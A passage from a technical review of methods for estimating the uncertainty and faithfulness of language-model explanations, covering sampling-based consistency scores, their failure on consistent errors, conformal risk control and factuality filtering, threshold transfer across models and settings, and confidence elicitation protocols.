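4. The confidence in option a is the weighted average of its probabilities:

confidence(a) = Σₙ ρₙ · p(a | eₙ) / Σₙ ρₙ

Suppose three explanations have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and give option B probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The confidence in B is the weighted average, (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.03) / 2.0 = 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple average. The weights should reduce the influence of explanations such as "the answer is always (a)", which can produce a confident answer without explaining anything.

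Becker and Soatto tested the method on five datasets covering common sense, common misconceptions, medicine, law and physics. They used up to 250 questions per dataset for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 100 for GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows averages over the five datasets. The last row gives results for a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

| Method | AUROC, GPT-3.5 | ECE, GPT-3.5 | AUROC, GPT-4 | ECE, GPT-4 |
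|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Weighted explanations | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Weighted explanations, step by step | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.14 |

The method ranks GPT-4's answers better than counting agreement does, but it barely improves the ranking for GPT-3.5 and doesn't improve calibration for either model. The GPT-4 result is also based on few errors, because the model answered 92 of the 100 physics questions and 85 of the 100 misconception questions correctly. Becker and Soatto give calibration less weight because it assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, which nobody can verify in advance. This is a good reason to be careful about reusing a calibration result on new questions, but researchers still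 need to measure calibration.

Judging the explanations contributed little. On GPT-3.5, the average AUROC was 0.81 both with the weights and when every explanation counted equally. It fell to 0.77 when the method kept the weights but used only each explanation's answer instead of the probabilities of all the options. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

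The score also performed worse when GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations after the answer instead of before it, with AUROC falling from 0.80 to 0.77 and ECE rising from 0.19 to 0.25. Many self-explanations are written after the answer. The score estimates the probability that the answer is correct, not that the explanation is faithful.

### Comparing explanations as graphs

Step agreement ignores how the steps depend on each other. Suppose the question is which season it is in Canada when it is summer in Australia. The location of each country is a separate fact, and the answer depends on combining the two. Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, represent this structure as a graph:

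1. The model lists the sub-questions it needs to answer, answers each one, and connects them into a path or network from the question to the conclusion.
2. The researchers repeat this to get ten graphs per question.
3. For each pair of graphs, a program finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other. Replacing one statement with another costs little if they have similar meanings, as measured by a language model's numerical representations of the text. Deleting a statement costs more if it is unlike the others in its graph.
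4. The uncertainty score is the variance of all the pairwise distances.

The last step is questionable because variance measures how uneven the distances are rather than how large they are. Suppose each pair of four explanations is 0.8 apart. The variance of the six distances is zero. If instead three explanations are identical and the fourth is 0.8 away from each of them, three distances are 0 and three are 0.8, so the variance is 0.16. The more consistent set therefore gets the higher uncertainty score. Using the average distance would avoid this, since it is 0.8 for the first set and 0.4 for the second.

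Da and colleagues tested the score on five models. Their ground truth was again early answering, measured as the share of partial chains that don't lead to the final answer. This share depends on the chain's length. If the complete chain always reproduces the answer, the maximum is 0.5 for a two-step chain and 0.9 for a ten-step chain.

A good uncertainty score should be high when faithfulness is low, so the two should be negatively correlated. The next table shows the correlations for yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and math word problems (GSM8K), computed over random sets of 20 questions. The rival is whichever of four simpler methods had the most negative correlation.

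| Model | BoolQ, graphs | BoolQ, best rival | GSM8K, graphs | GSM8K, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | −0.29 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.43 | −0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.24 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Phi-4 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.12 | −0.14 |

Da and colleagues state that the graph method consistently outperforms the others, but it has the most negative correlation with faithfulness in only six of the ten cases. Its strongest correlation, −0.43, accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in faithfulness. For Phi-4, the correlations are positive when they should be negative. Da and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to the models' difficulty producing valid graphs, and they recommend the method for models that follow instructions well.

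One rival is the step agreement from Tanneru and colleagues. The paper defines it as agreement, where high values mean low uncertainty, and doesn't mention reversing it before the comparison. If nobody reversed it, step agreement's correlation of −0.40 for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K means that the more consistent explanations were less faithful, which would contradict the 2023 finding.

### The consistency hypothesis

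All these methods assume that correct outputs resemble each other more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turn this assumption into three testable statements:

- A correct output is more similar to the correct outputs for the same question than a wrong output is.
- Correct outputs are more similar to each other than wrong outputs are to each other.
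- A correct output is more similar to all the other outputs than a wrong output is.

Only the last statement leads to a usable score, because it doesn't require knowing which outputs are correct. The researchers tested all three on eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and writing database queries. They generated 30 outputs per input, five at each of six temperatures, and measured similarity mainly by the share of words two outputs have in common.

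On average, all three statements held on every dataset, but they held less clearly for individual questions. On one set of factual questions, the researchers had to pool the outputs of about five questions at a time before the last statement passed a significance test in 60% of the groups. Even this result may be overstated, because the test treats the 435 pairs among 30 outputs as separate evidence. The effect was also weaker for a model with extra training on database queries, possibly because that training makes the wrong outputs more alike.

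For questions and summaries, the researchers counted an output as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference, so correct outputs share words almost by definition. The hypothesis also held for database queries, which are better evidence because the researchers ran each query and checked its result.

As a confidence score, average similarity had an AUROC of up to 0.85 on conversational questions, 0.80 on trivia and 0.76 on database queries. The average probability of the output's words reached 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62. An older consistency method scored 0.18, 0.20 and 0.31, which become 0.82, 0.80 and 0.69 when its ranking is reversed. The new way of averaging therefore improves on the older method by less than the published comparison suggests.

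*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), which examines errors by a language model that runs on Apple devices, provides more recent support. Agreement among five samples beat the best low-compute signal by 0.19 AUROC on trivia, where that signal was a combined confidence score, and by 0.11 on mathematical word problems, where it was response length.

### Consistently wrong and consistently unfaithful

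Sampling can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, because it only measures the randomness in the model's output. For example, a model that applies the wrong definition of "cell-based" to a record about malaria parasites may do so in all ten runs, and its explanations will then agree with each other despite the error.

These errors are common enough to matter. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reviews several studies of them. Tan and colleagues drew 15 samples per question and separated errors that appeared in every sample from those that varied. A standard consistency method detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but scored 0.46 on the constant ones, slightly worse than chance. Ding found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions on which more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure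 is approximate because students submitted the runs without recording the exact model versions. On Pinocchio, a benchmark of factual questions, sampling methods were also close to chance on the hard cases.

Ding also shuffled the answer options, and the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain positions in the list. Repeating the same prompt would not have revealed this bias, which is a good reason to vary the order and wording of the input as well as the random sampling. Comparing different models is a limited check because, according to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Ding found that confident errors recurred across providers.

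Models that reason at length before answering may make the problem worse. Althoubi tested this with two sizes of the Qwen3 model, which can run with its reasoning switched on or off. Any difference is therefore due to the reasoning and not to the model's training. For each problem, the study calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the answer a, this is

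C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If three of four wrong samples give the same answer, C is (3 × 2) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. C was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and two model sizes. For the larger model on competition mathematics, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the pattern also held when Althoubi looked only at problems the model got wrong in both modes.

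Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which most samples were wrong fell from 37% to 14%. Users of such models see fewer errors, but each error is more likely to look consistent.

Consistency is also a poor basis for choosing between models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares how consistently models apply medical concepts with how often they fall for known medical mistakes. Among models with similar medical knowledge, the more consistent ones fell for these mistakes more often. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict how often the model fell for mistakes on that concept.

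A model's explanations can be consistent but unfaithful. If a model refuses loans to applicants from one postcode but always gives low income as the reason, its explanations will agree perfectly across ten samples and ten paraphrases. Paraphrasing keeps the facts the same, so only a test that changes the postcode can expose the omission.

Low agreement can be misleading too. A model might solve the peach problem once by addition and once with an equation, and both explanations would be valid. If its reasoning differs from run to run, each explanation could also be faithful to its own run. A consistency score is therefore more useful when there should be only one right explanation, as with the cause of a pump failure, than when several could be right.

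### What sampling costs

The methods differ a lot in how often they call the model. Ten paraphrases take about 12 calls per question: one to write them, one for the original explanation and ten for the alternatives. Five weighted explanations take 15, because the model writes, judges and uses each one. Ten reasoning graphs with four sub-questions each take about 60, if the model answers every sub-question separately. Comparing the explanations takes additional computation. Two four-step chains contain 16 pairs of steps to check, although a small model can do that with little compute.

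Each call to a reasoning model can be very long. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. It tested three open models on 17 tasks and compared three scores: agreement among answers, verbalized confidence, and the equally weighted average of the two. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
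|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Verbalized confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Two samples with the combined score did better on average than eight samples with either score alone. This may be partly because two answers can only agree or disagree, which leaves many questions tied, and verbalized confidence breaks the ties. A single verbalized confidence was also far more informative than the near-constant ratings from 2023, although those ratings were for explanations rather than answers.

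Del and colleagues measured agreement only among final answers, as did Althoubi. Gani and colleagues resampled individual steps in reasoning models, but they did so to estimate internal confidence, and other estimators often gave different results. None of these studies tests whether agreement among a current reasoning model's explanations predicts their faithfulness. Using agreement for that purpose requires faithfulness labels for the same model. A small first trial would take two samples per case, add the verbalized confidence, and draw more samples only if they raise the AUROC on the labelled cases.

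## Setting thresholds with conformal guarantees

A consistency score with a good AUROC ranks explanations well, but it doesn't provide a cutoff for accepting them. A reviewer who accepts every explanation with an agreement above 0.8 doesn't know how many of them will be wrong. Conformal prediction methods use a calibration set of cases with known outcomes to choose a cutoff that keeps the average error rate on new, similar cases below a chosen limit. The limit holds even if the score is uncalibrated or inaccurate, but a poor score leads the methods to return long lists of possible answers or remove much of the text.

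### How a calibration set fixes the cutoff

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to the possible causes of a pump failure, and an engineer wants a short list that includes the true cause at least 90% of the time. The engineer has records of 200 past failures with known causes. Each failure's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the true cause, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The engineer sorts the 200 scores and takes the 181st smallest. If it is 0.85, the list for a new failure includes every cause with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives 0.60 to a worn seal, 0.20 to a blocked inlet, 0.12 to misalignment and 0.08 to a faulty bearing, the list contains the seal and the inlet.

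If the new failure is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it takes one of the first 181 is 181/201, or just over 90%, whereas the first 180 would give just under 90%. This calculation assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. According to *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), a random split of any fixed dataset satisfies this assumption, but it fails if someone picks the test cases after seeing the calibration set.

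A list of causes either contains the true one or doesn't. Explanations are often partly right, which calls for a loss that can take any value between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to such losses:

1. Choose a setting λ that controls how much the output includes, so that a larger λ includes more.
2. Define a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as λ grows, such as the share of important words that the output misses.
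3. Calculate the average loss R(λ) over the n calibration cases.
4. Use the smallest λ for which R(λ) is at most α − (1 − α)/n, where α is the chosen limit.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The correction (1 − α)/n allows for the new case, whose loss nobody knows yet. With that loss included, the average over all n + 1 cases would be (n · R(λ) + new loss) / (n + 1). The new loss is at most 1, so this average is certain to stay within α if

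(n · R(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Solving for R(λ) gives

R(λ) ≤ α − (1 − α)/n

Let λ* be the smallest setting that brings the average loss over all n + 1 cases down to α. It depends only on the collection of cases, not on which of them is new. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ* is the average over the collection, which is at most α. Calculating λ* requires the new case's label, but the chosen λ is at least as large, so the loss on the new case is no higher and its expected value is also at most α.

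With α = 0.1 and n = 200, the calibration loss must not exceed 0.0955. In the pump example, this allows 19 misses in 200 (0.095) but not 20, which gives the same cutoff as the 181st score. With nine cases the limit is zero, and with fewer it is negative, so no threshold can meet it and the method has to include everything, which is valid but useless. Setting α = 0.05 requires at least 19 cases, and α = 0.01 requires 99. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires the corrected limit to be strictly positive, which adds one case to each of these minimums.

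The expected loss averages over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so an unlucky calibration set can give a higher error rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the expected share of each polyp missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so losses of 11% were not unusual.

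A stricter guarantee requires the limit to hold with, say, 95% probability for the calibration set at hand. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses this version and finds that 25 cases can't certify a 10% limit even if none is an error. A system with a true error rate of 10% would produce 25 cases without an error about 7% of the time.

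The rule also assumes that the loss never rises as the selection grows. Some losses can break this assumption, such as the share of selected words that are unimportant. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule can then fail by almost any amount. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any larger one, but this can force very large outputs. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a kind of stability is enough for the guarantee. Procedures whose loss never rises have this stability automatically, and some others may have it too.

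### Selecting the important words in a question

Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, applied this rule to explanations. The explanation is a set of words from the question, and the ground truth is the set of words that human annotators marked as essential. A prompt asks the model to answer the question and give each word an importance score between 0 and 1. The selected set contains every word with a score of at least 1 − λ. The loss is the share of human-marked words that the set misses:

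loss = 1 − (marked words in the set) / (all marked words)

In an invented example, the question is "Which drug lowers fever in a child with chickenpox?" The annotators mark "lowers", "fever", "child" and "chickenpox", since aspirin is dangerous for children with this infection. The model gives 0.9 to "fever", 0.8 to "drug", 0.7 to "lowers", 0.6 to "chickenpox", 0.4 to "child" and less than 0.2 to the other words.

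| Cutoff (1 − λ) | Selected words | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | fever, drug | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | fever, drug, lowers, chickenpox | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | fever, drug, lowers, chickenpox, child | 0 |

Lowering the cutoff can only add words, so it never increases the loss, and the rule applies. The cutoff comes from the average loss over all the calibration questions, so every new question gets the same cutoff.

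Li and Huai tested the method with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on two sets of medical questions, MedMCQA (194,000 multiple-choice questions) and MedExpQA (622 clinical cases). They used 70% of the training questions to fine-tune the models and 30% for calibration, and averaged the results over ten trials. They set the limit α at 0.45 and 0.8, and the average loss stayed within the limit for every combination of model, dataset and α. For example, the loss for Gemini on MedExpQA was 0.44 against a limit of 0.45. Gemini's sets on MedMCQA at α = 0.45 contained 2.99 words on average. In one published example about a knee injury, the set had six words, including the marked words "lateral", "knee", "tackled" and "twisting".

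These limits are loose, since the sets only have to recover an average of 55% of the human-marked words at α = 0.45 and 20% at α = 0.8. Li and Huai conclude from the figure of 2.99 that fewer than three words can give users a correct explanation, but a set that may miss almost half of the essential words on average is at best a partial explanation. The experiments don't show how large the sets would be at a limit of 0.1, which is closer to what a doctor would need.

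It is also hard to judge whether 2.99 words is a good result, because Li and Huai don't compare the model's importance scores with random ones. Random scores would satisfy the same guarantee but would require about 55% of the words in each question, or 11 words in a 20-word question. The comparison would show how much the model's scores contribute.

Anyone who copies the method should check the threshold rule, because the paper's main text uses the corrected limit but the algorithm in its appendix compares the calibration loss with α itself. The difference is negligible with thousands of questions, but with 50 questions and α = 0.1, the limit should be 0.082 rather than 0.1.

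### Questions with altered wording

Real questions contain typos and odd phrasing that the calibration questions may lack, which breaks exchangeability. Li and Huai offer a variant that assumes the noisy question differs from a clean one in at most d words, each replaced with a word from a known list of its synonyms. The method generates every version of the question within d such substitutions and scores the words in each. It then gives each word its highest score from any version and applies the old cutoff.

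The clean question is one of these versions, so each of its words scores at least as high as it would have on the clean question alone. The new set therefore contains every word the method would have selected from the clean question, so its loss can't be higher. In tests with Gemini on altered MedMCQA questions, the ordinary method often exceeded the limit, while the variant stayed within it with slightly larger sets.

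The guarantee covers only substitutions from the synonym lists, so it doesn't cover unlisted typing errors or sentences with a new structure. An exhaustive search also takes a lot of computation. A 20-word question with three alternatives per word and up to two substitutions has 1,771 versions, each of which needs its own scores.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the average recovery of human-marked words. Recovering these words doesn't show that they determined the model's answer, because the earlier comparison with human-marked reasons showed that explanations can match people's marks better while being less faithful. One could apply the same rule to a different target, such as the words whose replacement changes the model's answer. The guarantee would then cover their average recovery, and each model would need its own labels.

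The guarantee applies to the average loss across questions, so it doesn't limit the loss on any single question. Sets that recover every marked word for 55% of questions and none for the other 45% have an average loss of exactly 45%. Average loss can also differ between groups of questions. If 90% of questions are short with an average loss of 5%, and 10% are long with an average loss of 55%, the overall average is 10%. Someone who needs a guarantee for long questions can define the groups in advance and fit a threshold for each, if every group has enough calibration cases.

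Small sets aren't guaranteed either, because selecting the whole question always gives a loss of zero. When sets are made of complete explanations instead, even the largest possible set may have too high a loss. Suppose a model writes ten explanations of each pump failure, and the set should contain at least one correct explanation. If all ten are wrong for 30 of 200 calibration failures, no cutoff can bring the loss much below 15%. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimating the minimum achievable loss before choosing α.

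### Removing doubtful claims

For longer text, the usual approach is to remove parts until the rest is probably true. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a method that splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those below a cutoff. The goal is for every remaining claim to be true. The method assumes that the new question and its answer are exchangeable with those in the calibration set.

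The cutoff is based on the lowest score in each calibration answer above which every claim is true. If an answer has true claims scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and false claims scoring 0.6 and 0.3, that score is 0.6, and only the claims scoring 0.9 and 0.8 are kept. With 200 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the 181st smallest of these scores becomes the cutoff for new answers. At least 90% of the new answers should then contain no false claims after filtering.

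An empty answer satisfies this target, because it contains nothing false. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on biographies, mathematics and search-engine questions. The models received reference material, and other models scored their claims against it. At strict limits, filtering removed many true claims and left some answers empty. The paper therefore also reports how often any text remains and whether it is enough to answer the question.

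A larger scoring model didn't reliably help. On the biographies, a small model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim did as well as or better than the language models. By the paper's estimates, it also needs about one thirtieth as much computation as gpt-oss-20b for the same amount of text.

### Keeping the support for each step

Deleting claims one at a time can leave a conclusion without its premises. In a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the step "p² is even" follows from the equation "p² = 2q²". If the filter removes the equation but keeps the step, the step has no support, even though it is true within the proof.

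Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, deal with this by drawing a graph of which steps depend on which. After the cutoff removes the doubtful steps, the method also removes any step that has lost one of its supporting steps. This gives a stricter guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, every remaining step is correct and so is everything it depends on. The guarantee again assumes exchangeability, this time between the calibration problems and the new problem, each taken together with its graph.

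In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) report that the original score, based on how often steps recur in repeated samples, makes the method remove up to 60% of the true steps at limits below 10%. They trained a simple statistical model to score steps so that the method keeps more of them. It kept up to 141% more true steps on 202 competition mathematics problems, and up to 61% more on a broader set of 710 problems. After training, they fit the cutoff with the original procedure, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how good the trained score is.

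*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the original method still removed every step from many outputs and kept an average of only 17% of the steps. The paper's alternative checks the score while the model is writing and stops once the score crosses a calibrated threshold.

Users of this method can also choose a different target event, in which the output includes every correct step. That suits a reader who will check the steps anyway and mainly wants to keep the correct ones, but it lets some false steps through. The stopping rule requires a score that never falls as the reasoning grows, so the researchers add a length penalty. Because they can't calculate a penalty large enough for every possible input, they use the calibration cases as a guide.

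### Certifying the beginning of a reasoning chain

A chain of reasoning often starts well and goes wrong at a particular step. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, cut the chain at the first step whose estimated risk of error exceeds a threshold and keep the part before it. If the calibration chains and the new chain are exchangeable, the probability that the kept part contains a step the annotators marked as wrong is at most α. Steps within a chain can depend on each other in any way, because the proof treats each whole chain as one case.

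A higher risk threshold keeps more text and can only add errors, so the method chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

(1 + calibration chains with an error in the kept part) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This is the earlier rule in another form, and with α = 0.05 it needs at least 19 chains.

One of the paper's examples is a word problem about a card collection with 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards. The owner loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the question is what percentage of the collection is now water. The model correctly calculated the initial total of 90 and the 32 remaining water cards, with risk scores of 0.004 and 0.000. The third step, which had a score of 0.473, added the 14 new cards to 90 but did not subtract the 8 lost ones. The threshold was 0.156, so the method kept the first two steps. Another attempt that started from these steps reached the right answer of 33%.

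Cheung and colleagues compared this with a method that accepts or rejects whole chains, using the same risk scores and a 5% limit. The last column gives the average distance between the cut and the last step before the first error, as a share of the chain's length.

| Problems | Method | Steps kept | Distance from the ideal cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Accept or reject whole chains | 95.8% | 4.5% |
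| Arithmetic | Keep the beginning | 97.2% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K word problems | Accept or reject whole chains | 77.9% | 15.9% |
| GSM8K word problems | Keep the beginning | 81.6% | 11.7% |

The improvement is small, and the confidence intervals overlap for the word problems. The share of steps kept is high partly because the material is easy, with only 1,006 marked errors in 19,311 steps across the two datasets. On the word problems, 6.4% of chains lost every step.

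The researchers also gave the kept steps to four models and had them finish the problem. In five of eight model-dataset combinations, this produced more right answers than the best alternative (the question alone, the full chain or the accept-or-reject method). The largest gain was 5.5 percentage points, and in the other three combinations accuracy fell by about one point. Among chains that originally had a wrong answer, accuracy was 20 points lower than with the question alone when the kept steps included a marked error.

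Scores with a good AUROC for individual steps didn't always preserve more of the chain, because a single false alarm near the start removes everything after it. Cheung and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a score by how much text it preserves at a fixed limit. They also state that the certificate doesn't cover the final answer, the truth of steps the annotators misjudged, or whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

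### When the inputs change

These guarantees no longer hold when new cases differ systematically from the calibration set. The threshold is often too loose if the new cases are harder and too cautious if they are easier. *SCOPE* (2026) studies language models that judge which of two answers is better and abstain when they are unsure. When the threshold was set on an easy benchmark to limit the error rate to 10%, the error rate on harder benchmarks reached 20%. Thresholds set on harder benchmarks were too cautious on the easy one, with error rates between 3.5% and 6.7%. Between two benchmarks of similar difficulty, the error rate stayed within the limit.

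An overly cautious threshold can make a system useless. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, one model answered 28.8% of questions on a science test when its threshold came from a general knowledge test, and 69.5% when its threshold was fitted on science questions. Qwen and Gemma models with transferred thresholds answered none.

Chen and colleagues simulated a more dangerous change by replacing some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of filtered answers without a false claim fell well below its target. Adding false claims to the calibration set didn't restore the target when they made up 10% of that set and 25% of the test set. Matching the proportions restored it but left many more answers empty, because the scores didn't separate the planted claims from true ones.

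If new questions cover different topics, one can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble them. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing numerical representations of the questions' meaning. On questions from different academic subjects, its prediction sets included the right answer more often than the standard method's did. These weights correct for a different mix of questions, but they don't help if the model now makes different mistakes on the same questions.

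### When the model or its settings change

A threshold calibrated on one model may not work for another, because their scores can be on different scales. Suppose a second model gives every word half the score that the first does. The two models rank the words in the same order and have the same AUROC. If the first model's scores never exceed 0.9 and its cutoff is 0.6, the second model's scores never exceed 0.45, so the same cutoff selects no words and misses every marked one. Recalibrating on the second model would give a cutoff of 0.3 and exactly the same sets as the first.

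Even a single model's scores can change scale when its inference settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models at 12 settings, combining four temperatures with three levels of quantization (the precision at which a model's numbers are stored). They fixed one setting for deployment and fitted thresholds at each of the 12 in turn, aiming for 90% of the prediction sets to contain the right answer.

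| Benchmark | Same setting | Average of the other 11 settings | Worst of the other 11 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia (sorting texts by subject) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

A change in temperature alone can do this. For example, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for two answers into 0.90 and 0.10. A cutoff of 0.2 keeps both answers at temperature 1 but drops the second at 0.5, even though the second may be correct.

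For deployments where the setting can vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser tested a cautious alternative. They fitted a threshold for each setting and used the one that gives the largest sets. This restored the target coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets longer. The method works only for settings in the calibration set, so it wouldn't protect against a new model.

Further training can have the same effect. *Continual Calibration* (2026) finds that after fine-tuning, the share of sets containing the right answer can collapse before accuracy falls. Monitoring only accuracy would miss this, so the paper recommends keeping a few labelled cases from each task and refitting the threshold after every update.

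The procedure works with any model because the proof does not depend on how the scores are produced. Li and Huai's word sets require new scores on the calibration questions for each new model, but the human marks stay the same. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) fitted separate thresholds for two models in two languages, and its answer sets contained the right answer at the intended rate in every setting. But where a model's accuracy was low, many sets included most or all of the answer options.

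For Qwen, one of the two models, one-option sets contained the right answer less often than the target. Larger sets, which more easily contain the right answer, raised the overall average. A user who treats a one-option set as "90% certain" would therefore be overconfident, even though the overall guarantee holds.

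## Measuring confidence the same way for every model

A threshold fitted at one temperature can fail at another, even for the same model. Similarly, if one team asks model A for a percentage and another reads model B's confidence from its word probabilities, the results could differ because of the models or because of the methods. Researchers therefore have to use the same elicitation protocol for every model before comparing them. This protocol consists of the prompt, scale, context, sampling and grading rule they use to obtain a confidence.

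*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three measures of confidence in five small Qwen2.5 models. The models gave a whole number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and decided whether to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. The rank correlation was 0.13 between the numbers and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the decisions, and −0.07 between the numbers and the decisions. The researchers had required at least 0.60 for each pair in advance.

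Under those rules, answering is better than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90% confidence or more. The weak correlations are partly a ceiling effect, because 87% of the stated confidences were 90% or higher and so varied little.

### The same answer in three contexts

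Changing the prompt usually changes the answers too, which makes it hard to tell what happened to the confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, avoided this by keeping the answers fixed:

1. A model answers a question and states the probability that its answer is right, in a single reply. It writes the answer after the word "Guess:".
2. A fixed rule marks the answer right or wrong.
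3. The researchers place the same answer after three different texts and calculate its token confidence each time. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the pieces of the answer. For two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, it is √0.36 = 0.6.

The stated confidence and the correctness label stay the same, so only the token confidence can change. The study tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short-answer questions, and the table gives averages over all 20 combinations.

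| Text before the answer | Token confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Question in the user's message, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Original prompt in the user's message, "Guess:" in the reply | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so it ranked the answers better than token confidence in the first two contexts and worse in the third.

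To see how much this affects a comparison, Kim and Kang calculated the gap between the two scores for each combination. In the first context, the ECE gap averaged 0.304 in size, and moving to the third context changed it by 0.287. The AUROC gap was 0.145 and changed by 0.189. The two scores swapped order in 8 of the 20 combinations on each measure, counting only cases where the gap's 95% interval excluded zero in both contexts.

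The average ECE of token confidence hardly differed between contexts because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 combinations in the first context and above accuracy in all 20 in the third. The third context usually gave the better calibration where accuracy was over 50%, but never where it was under 50%.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a context that inflated them all without changing their order would leave it the same. It rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so many right answers must have moved above wrong ones in the ranking.

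Most of this came from the instruction to give only a short guess, which raised the AUROC of token confidence from 0.55 to 0.72. Asking for a probability as well changed it by at most about 0.03. Two prompts that don't mention confidence can therefore give different results, so a report has to include the whole prompt.

The shift also appeared in four larger models, the largest of which has 72 billion parameters. It was small for four of the five original models when they chose from lettered options. Nobody has repeated the experiment with explanations.

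Kim and Kang compared two scores within each model, but the same effect could be mistaken for a difference between models. If one paper measures token confidence in the first context and another measures it in the third, the second paper's model will look much better at ranking its answers, even if both papers tested the same model. Published work does vary in this way. For 11 of the 15 methods that Kim and Kang reviewed, researchers stated clearly where they obtained the probability-based score. Six of those methods took it from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five took it from one that did.

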